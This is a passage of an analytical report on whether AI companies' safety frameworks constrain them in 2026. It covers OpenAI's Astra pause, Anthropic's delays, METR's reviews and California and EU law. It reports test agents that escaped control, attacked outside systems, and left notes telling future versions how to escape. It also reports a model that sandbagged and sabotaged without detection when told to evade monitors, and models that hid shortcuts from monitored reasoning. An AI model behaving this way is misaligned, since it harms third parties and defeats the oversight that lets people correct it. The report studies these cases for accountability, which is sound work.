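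OpenAI does not appear to have published one since. It had said on 28 July that it never meant to release the prototype, and that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access. Those steps are close to what a halt would have required for the prototype, whatever its rating. But the framework does not specify whether "further development" covers only the model itself or also successors that use the same methods. If it covers successors, deactivating the prototype would not have been enough.

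Johnston also revived the February complaint. OpenAI had said in February that its misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy, and the agents in July had reportedly acted on their own for days. "So where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked. OpenAI's earlier defence would not work for these models, but it could argue that a test is not an "internal deployment". If that is right, the duty did not cover the activity that turned out to be dangerous.

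OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) partly confirms the problem. Before the break-in, the company concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run or other use in which a model had access to tools. The post doesn't discuss whether the framework required more monitoring.

### August: a model that might be Critical

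On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It announced this the next day and said Astra had played no part in the break-in. It then tightened security, extended monitoring to all work Astra did as an agent, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

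Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra but told the press it would eventually release the model. The article describes the delay as possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

On 18 August OpenAI gave a fuller account, saying it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the first time that OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. An earlier pause, which OpenAI disclosed on 20 July, applied to use rather than training. The company said it had suspended internal use of a long-running model that got around its restrictions, and had restored limited access after testing new monitors.

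OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September allow a partial reconstruction of what stopped.

| Work | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the break-in | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some training of Astra | After the break-in; exact date not given | After two weeks, on a smaller scale |
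| A large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | Date not given; still on hold on 18 August | 28 August |
| Work on Astra that did not meet the new security controls | From 7 August | As each piece of work met them; many were still waiting on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Date not given | Still on hold on 1 September |

During the pause, OpenAI continued its other research and product work, as well as training and testing of Astra that met the new controls. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and said that the security work had seriously delayed its research.

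The two-week pause, which attracted the most attention, is weak evidence that OpenAI applied the Critical clause. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it described the pause as a response to the break-in alone. The restrictions on Astra from 7 August are better evidence, because OpenAI linked them to the threshold at the time.

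### What "halt further development" required

The clause is short, but it leaves open what must stop, when the duty begins and what ends it.

Read literally, "halt" means stopping all training of the model. OpenAI did not do that, since it continued some training of Astra under the new controls. But the framework's introduction requires only safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, which implies that development can continue if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's approach of checking each piece of work separately fits the introduction better than it fits the table.

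The date the duty began matters just as much, because the duty applies to a model that "reaches" the threshold. On 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached it, and on 18 August it wrote that Astra "may" have. Fortune treated the rating as settled that same day, but OpenAI confirmed it only on 1 September, in a post that also declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

If the duty began on 7 August, OpenAI continued some development for three weeks while its policy required it to halt, and critics could call that a conduct gap. If the duty began with the confirmation, OpenAI may never have had to halt, and it restricted Astra before its policy strictly required it to. But a company could also use this second reading to avoid a halt, by continuing its tests until the safeguards were ready and only then declaring that the model had reached the threshold. Nothing published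 suggests that OpenAI delayed the rating for this reason, and a company trying to do so would be unlikely to announce its suspicion within a day, as OpenAI did.

In February, OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as enough to apply a High rating and the safeguards it believed went with that rating. If the same rule held for Critical, the duty to halt began on the earlier date, in the first week of August. Compliance with the framework would be much easier to check if it specified how much evidence triggers each duty.

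The condition for ending a halt is even weaker, because the clause does not define the "Critical standard" that the safeguards must meet. OpenAI therefore had to write the test, apply it and decide whether it had passed, all within a few weeks. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, saying that its new safety and security requirements were in place. It described the kinds of controls, such as isolating the computers that run a model's code, but gave no measurable level they had to reach.

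One of the new rules is precise enough to check. Staff are expected to pause an activity if monitoring suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary and they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor with the alert logs could count how often they paused. If OpenAI had set a similar rule for the whole training run, stating how many failures would keep it on hold, an outsider could have checked whether the company restarted the run too soon.

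### September: confirmation and release within three days

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In an assessment directed by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-defended web browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

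Johnston had suggested in July that the definition might require something like control of an operating system. This could explain why OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and Sol as High, though the post does not compare Astra with the models in the break-in on this point. The Astra rating also shows how OpenAI interprets its threshold. OpenAI's published examples cover one browser and one operating system, while the first condition refers to "many" critical systems. The company may have had more evidence, or it may have relied on the second condition.

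In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". As evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the July incident, with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

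These are large improvements, but they don't establish what level is sufficient. A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent means about one attempt in twelve got past the model itself, and outsiders don't know how many of those the additional filters would have stopped. The test based on the break-in covers a failure OpenAI already knew about, so it is weaker evidence about new ones. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

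One result weighed against releasing Astra. Much of OpenAI's protection depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI still considered the release justified, partly because Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. That argument is reasonable if Astra behaves as well outside the tests as in them, but weaker monitoring makes this harder to check.

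OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 28 days after concluding that it might be Critical and two days after confirming that it was. The company restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

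OpenAI itself judged the safeguards sufficient. *Path to Astra* does not mention what the company's Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether anyone disagreed. In August, OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model's abilities. The September post mentions outside attempts to defeat the safeguards, but no results from government tests. Most of the detailed evidence appeared in the system card on release day, so the public could not examine it before the decision.

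A dispute about staffing makes the internal process harder to assess. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team's research leaders all reported to the company's head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in separate groups were responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. This arrangement could work well, and the reports do not show that it affected Astra's assessment. But a company that judges itself needs someone who can see all the risks together, and outsiders can't tell how well that worked in August.

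No outsider appears to have documented that the release itself breached OpenAI's framework. The framework lets OpenAI release a Critical model once it judges the risk sufficiently minimised, and OpenAI made that judgement. A superficial review would be a procedure gap, but showing that the review was superficial would require the advisory group's recommendation and the evidence behind it.

### The rewritten framework

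On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, which it said no longer covered everything its stronger models required. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the rewrite was already under way.

The new version does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, but OpenAI has published two related documents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that companies should write a structured argument about risk before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. It gives initial guidelines and says OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and outside release. Neither seems to replace the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI rated and released Astra under the existing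 version.

It is too early to tell whether OpenAI's rewrite of its framework will create a revision gap. Critics could suspect one because OpenAI announced the rewrite while it was deciding how to apply the framework's strictest clause. But there are good reasons for a rewrite. The break-in happened during a test, a stage the old framework covers poorly, and a version with firm duties for testing and training would be stricter. The Critical row will be the part to compare. If the new text replaces "halt further development" with a duty to pause only the work that lacks adequate controls, it will match what OpenAI did with Astra, which conflicted with the old wording. If it keeps the halt and defines the evidence that starts and ends it, outsiders will be able to judge the next case more easily.

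### Anthropic: a delay its policy did not require

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a similar promise to pause, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* noted. Anthropic's current policy requires a delay only if the company has a clear lead over its rivals and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

Anthropic's clearest threshold decisions of 2026 concerned biological and chemical weapons. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower of two thresholds, which concerns known types of weapon. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. It made Claude Fable 5.2, a version with strong safeguards, generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research had to apply for access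 to Mythos.

Assessing models against thresholds is a routine part of Anthropic's policy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. If he is right, a trigger gap could arise even if everyone at Anthropic followed the policy honestly.

On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026):

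- Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the conditions for a compulsory delay had been met. The condition about competitors almost certainly had not been met, at least for released models. The research group Epoch AI reported in November that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's capabilities index. The companies' unreleased models might compare differently.

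The release pause comes closest to something the policy might require, because inadequate filters could leave a model at a biological threshold without enough protection. But the pause covers new frontier models whatever thresholds they have reached. The 14-day wait also seems to go beyond the policy. Anthropic calls it an experiment, so the company can drop it without breaking a promise.

All three measures are therefore easier to reverse than a commitment in the policy. Anthropic could start pretraining early or resume releases without revising the policy, so comparing its versions would not reveal the change. Anthropic's delay has a date, unlike OpenAI's hold on its large training run, but outsiders cannot see when pretraining starts and would have to rely on Anthropic or its staff to tell them.

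Research can also continue during a delay in pretraining, so a six-week delay in one training run need not put the company six weeks behind. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though that figure comes from a model of AI progress and depends on its assumptions.

The two companies can't be ranked by the length of their pauses because they paused different things. OpenAI held back reinforcement learning and restricted a model it already had, while Anthropic postponed the start of a new one. OpenAI acted under a clause that required a halt, and it carried out part of one. Anthropic had removed most of its duty to pause nine months earlier, but still chose to delay. Someone who had read only the two frameworks would have expected OpenAI to pause but not Anthropic.

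### Google: a training mistake outside the release rule

Google's best-documented case from 2026 was a training mistake, not a model reaching a danger threshold. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October, describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

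Google used the case to explain why it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The mistake went against that practice but did not breach the main release rule in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. That rule covers releases but not further development, so a training run that made a model's reasoning less informative would not trigger it.

This is a gap in that rule, and it matters beyond Google because companies increasingly rely on models' written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, as OpenAI did with Astra. A training error can weaken that protection without making the model more capable, so a framework triggered only by dangerous abilities could miss the change. The public knows about this case because Google chose to publish the numbers.

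## What auditors, regulators and courts can check

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the companies' own accounts. Outsiders can test these accounts in six main ways, which the table lists roughly in order of how far they reach into a company.

| Means of checking | Who grants access | Who can withhold it | What can become public | Gaps it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
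| Public documents | The company, by publishing | The company, unless a law requires publication | Everything | Coverage and revision; others if the company admits them |
| Tests of released models | The company, to its customers | The company, by closing accounts or limiting functions | Usually all results | Trigger; conduct, if a promised safeguard fails |
| Invited review | The company, by agreement | The company, through the terms | Whatever the terms allow | Trigger and procedure; others if the terms are broad |
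| Reports by employees | Nobody, since employees already have it | The company, by restricting who sees what | Often little, because protected reports go to officials | Any, within what the employee saw |
| Regulators | The law | The company, until a court enforces the demand | Whatever confidentiality rules allow | Any that the law covers |
| Courts | A judge | The company, if the judge accepts its objections | Filings and rulings, except sealed parts | Any that matters to the legal claims |

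Reviewers with deeper access usually face tighter limits on what they can publish. Readers of an invited review have to trust the reviewer about evidence they can't see, whereas anyone can repeat a comparison of two published frameworks.

### Testing the models

A customer with an ordinary account can check some promises. If a filter lets through requests that the company promised it would block, there may be a conduct gap. If a model can do something that the company's framework treats as a danger threshold, but the company has rated the model below that threshold, there is a trigger gap. Reassuring results are weaker evidence, because a customer can't tell whether a model that refuses a request could have carried it out, and the company may have a stronger model that no customer can reach.

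Government testers can avoid the first problem, because companies sometimes give them models with the safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

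The institute showed some independence by publishing its own report of the incident on 4 August 2026, although the episode reflected badly on its testing as well as on the model. But a test of this kind shows only how a model behaves, not who at the company saw the results, what they decided or whether the framework required a different decision.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Reviewers need access to a company to learn about its decisions, and for now they mostly get it by invitation. METR did much of this work in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents could escape their developers' control. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut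 from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

The most revealing case is an October review of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which concentrates on Mythos 5 and a model called only "Model 2", argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is unlikely. It gives three main reasons: the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", severe hidden misalignment is itself unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if the models were misaligned.

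Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

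These conclusions are consistent. A misaligned model that isn't very capable may be unable to cause a catastrophe, even if its developer can't reliably tell that it is misaligned. But limited capability provides less reassurance as models improve. If METR is right, Anthropic can't apply its July conclusion to a more capable model without stronger safeguards or better evidence about the model's alignment.

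The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each omission, since a detailed account of how a monitor failed could help someone defeat it. But people who read only the public version still got too favourable an impression of the monitoring, and they could not have discovered this by comparing published documents.

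Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on the internal report, so they did not check that report against Anthropic's logs. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing from the company and did not change its conclusions. A veto can still distort the public record, because outsiders may never hear of a review that a company blocked.

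In May, METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier Anthropic report about the risk that models could automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used the model, and METR criticised its small sample and wording. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a small error that readers who had only Anthropic's summary could not have noticed. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

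### How much an invited reviewer can do

In October 2026 Anthropic announced more generous terms that gave six METR staff company equipment, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). The article adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

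Two documents published on 5 November show some of what fuller access can achieve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That would be a trigger gap, and it would be especially hard for outsiders to find because the relevant evidence concerns how much AI speeds up work inside Anthropic.

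The public can't examine most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to reveal where they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up, which is believable, since rivals would like to know how Anthropic uses AI to do research faster. The redactions still leave readers relying on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

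Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded reviewers to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw.

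There is evidence against part of the first objection: METR called Anthropic's report inadequate when Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing. Social ties could still soften a reviewer's judgement without anyone noticing, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to hold back criticism.

The second objection is partly about the number of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. If METR's six staff had read the flagged transcripts at one minute each, every staff member would have needed almost 13 years of full-time work. Human reviewers can only take samples or use automated searches, and both can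 miss things.

Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and the overlooked set contained a fourth incident, from January. Six reviewers may therefore achieve more than expected for such a small group, because a company that has to hand over its records also has to go through them. An outside test of OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 also found gaps.

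Gyges makes its strongest argument about authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic. A law could change that. Early proposals in California would have required third-party audits, but the law firm Steptoe notes that the legislature settled on narrower duties.

### Employees who report breaches

Employees can observe a company's practices without being invited in. They may also know things that no document records, such as that nobody at a review meeting had read the test results. When staff carry out a procedure in name only, the people in the room are often the only witnesses. But each employee sees just part of the company and risks losing their job by speaking up.

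SB 53, California's AI safety act, protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act, if they have reasonable cause to believe this. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

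These provisions do not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, or an engineer on another team who notices that a colleague skipped a test. The engineer may still be protected by California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports to the authorities about suspected violations of law. Skipping a test that a developer's framework requires usually would not have broken the law before 2026, but it can now, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

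Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that includes whistleblower protections for staff working on the most advanced models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

### What California's law requires

O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes SB 53 as the state's second attempt at comprehensive rules for the largest AI companies, after the governor vetoed a bill in 2024. The main duties took effect on 1 January 2026. For a large developer, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes as one with at least $500 million in annual revenue, they work as follows:

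1. The developer publishes a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.
2. It must do what the framework says.
3. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.
4. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these reports are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.
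5. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about its compliance with the framework. There is an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

Only the attorney general can bring a case under these provisions, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

Suppose a company's framework promises an outside test of every model before release, and the company releases one without a test. Under SB 53, the attorney general can treat this as a violation. If the framework promises outside tests only "where appropriate", the state has to prove that a test was appropriate. If the company deletes the promise before the release, then publishes the new text and a reason within 30 days, it has probably complied. SB 53 gives the state a remedy for procedure and conduct gaps, but allows revision gaps as long as the company explains the change.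 The law may encourage companies to promise less.

A company also has some choice about which document it treats as its legal framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticised Anthropic for writing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and contains no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz reproduces the criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) and reports that Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility. If the compliance document is the one SB 53 enforces, Anthropic could break a stricter promise in its main policy without violating the duty to follow its framework, though the ban on misleading statements might still apply.

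The duty to report incidents also has gaps. Quiroz-Gutierrez explains that companies must generally report a loss of control within 15 days if it causes harm, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If an agent escapes from a test and hurts nobody, the company may never report it to the state.

In August 2026, a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to close some of these gaps by having the law require stronger security and monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI had lobbied against the original bill. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could burden smaller competitors but could also be necessary. Whatever OpenAI's motive, mandatory monitoring would at least create records that an investigator could request.

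No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The best-known accusation is the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI broke the act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan reported the claim in February, and OpenAI disputes it. A case over the release would depend on whether a court accepted OpenAI's reading of its own framework.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

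A signatory must give its safety framework, and every update to it, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office gets the full text even if the public sees only a summary. This should make revision gaps easier to find, because the office will have a dated copy of each version, including any that a company later replaces on its website under the same name. California's rule also gives the public an explanation, but the explanation may come up to 30 days after the change.

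Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to add safeguards or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

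Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, so the Commission would have to prove a breach of the act. It does not seem to have announced any fines under these rules yet. The AI Office may be asking companies hard questions in private, but it can read a lot that it can't publish, as can the congressional committees that receive reports on weapons.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

American states can act against an AI company without an AI law. On 3 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, citing consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful activity, and stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced cyberattacks until it could run them safely.

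The letter asks OpenAI to preserve records, including its policies for keeping tests safe and any internal complaints about missing safeguards. It is not a court order, but a company that destroys relevant evidence after such a request risks sanctions if a case follows. An investigator with both the policies and the complaints could compare what OpenAI told its staff to do with what staff said was happening.

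The list also shows how investigators depend on earlier disclosures. In it, the attorneys general request notes that an AI agent reportedly left for future versions of itself, with instructions for escaping OpenAI's constraints. They knew about the notes from press reports and could hardly have requested them specifically otherwise.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, two months after his office confirmed that it was investigating the break-in, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for things a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved, and no court has ruled on any of these claims.

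| What the state alleges | Public support so far | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies | The complaint's introduction names no particular policy | Which policies, and whether they match any published commitment |
| OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests | OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not monitor every training run before the break-in | What exactly it promised, and whether that was misleading |
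| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI admitted this to the attorney general's office | What counts as a loss of control, and how serious each case was |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | The state's description of the documents it received | What the subpoenas demanded, and OpenAI's reasons for withholding material |

The first allegation comes closest to a finding about policy and practice, but "internal policies" could mean security rules that OpenAI never published. Proving that staff broke those rules would not prove that OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework. The second allegation is more directly about public promises. The state would have to show that OpenAI described its testing misleadingly, and could show this even if no framework required the safeguards in question.

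The figure of 80 comes from the state's account of what OpenAI admitted. A loss of control could be anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, so when Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", he could have given the impression of 80 similar attacks. The complaint's introduction does describe several other serious cases, including one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

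OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office. In the statement Barmann quotes, Pusateri does not address the number of incidents or the subpoenas. Anthropic's four incidents give some support to the claim that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. However, the counts of four and 80 are not comparable, because Anthropic was counting cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, a narrower category than loss of control. A shared problem also would not excuse OpenAI if its own safeguards were inadequate.

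The state says in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". If this is accurate, an official with a legal right to documents received little more than any member of the public could find, and probably less than METR learned when it investigated the same break-in by agreement. A company has a reason to be more open with an invited reviewer, who can't sue it. To get more, a state has to ask a judge to enforce its demands, or file a suit and request documents in the case.

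The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision. Neither the caption nor the introduction cites SB 53, so the act does not appear to be the basis of the case. It could still matter indirectly, because the unfair competition law lets the state treat a violation of another law as an unlawful business practice. The older laws have advantages for the state, because a judge can use them to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and a nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI chose to write in its framework.

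Because of that choice of laws, a judge could find that OpenAI's testing endangered the public without deciding whether the company followed its own published framework. The case could still produce evidence on that question, since a court can compel sworn testimony and the release of internal messages, test logs and risk assessments. But OpenAI can ask the judge to seal material that contains trade secrets or could help attackers. If the two sides settle early, the public may see an order and a payment, but few of the documents and no findings of fact.

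## How to tell whether a policy constrains behaviour

Even if the case against OpenAI put every internal message about its testing before a judge, the messages would mostly show whether staff followed the company's rules. To learn whether the rules made a difference, an observer also has to estimate what the company would have done without them. For any one act, such as delaying a release, the constraint is the difference between two chances:

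**Constraint = P(act | policy) − P(act | no policy)**

P(act | policy) is the chance that a company delays a release when it has the policy, and P(act | no policy) is the chance that the same company would delay it without one. The constraint is the difference between the two, so if they are 0.9 and 0.3, the constraint is 0.6. Nobody can watch a company make the same decision with and without a policy, so observers always have to infer part of the answer.

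### Perfect records and useful promises

Two invented companies each promise to have outsiders test every model before release, and each then releases ten models.

| | Models tested with the promise | Models it would have tested anyway | Breaches | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Company B | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |

Company A has always kept its promise to test models before release, but it would have tested them anyway. Company B broke its promise three times, yet the promise led it to test five models that it would otherwise have released untested. Company A is still the more careful of the two.

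Political scientists faced this problem with treaties. In the 1990s several scholars noted that states mostly comply with treaties even without enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states can choose treaties that require little of them. They gave the example of a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because the local orchestra has lost three quarters of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes at concerts than a rival. She has overlooked that the orchestra may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues therefore proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done.

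States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) examines the effect of that promise using data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments about 26 per cent of the time, and non-signatories about 76 per cent. But the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before they signed. After adjusting for reasons to sign that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets, von Stein concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

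*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply, disputes the statistical method and argues that a treaty can both attract states that already intend to comply and hold them to their promise later. The IMF also encouraged members to remove restrictions before they signed, so some may have removed them in order to sign. In that case, the treaty influenced them before it bound them. An AI company might similarly hire a security team in the months before it publishes a framework, and a comparison that started on publication day would miss the effect.

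### How much one pause should change your mind

An observer of a single company can still work out how far one event should change their opinion of whether a policy binds, even without 133 members to compare. The calculation uses odds, so a 25 per cent chance that the policy binds becomes 1 to 3.

**New odds = old odds × P(evidence | policy binds) ÷ P(evidence | policy does not bind)**

Evidence matters only to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. In both invented cases below, a company's framework requires a pause, and the observer starts with odds of 1 to 3 that the framework binds the company.

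In the hypothetical scandal case, the company pauses after its model causes a public outcry. The observer thinks a company with a binding framework would pause with a probability of 0.8. But the outcry alone might well have led to a pause, so the observer puts the probability at 0.4 even if the framework does nothing. Because 0.8 is twice 0.4, the pause doubles the odds that the framework is binding. They rise to 2 to 3, a probability of 40 per cent.

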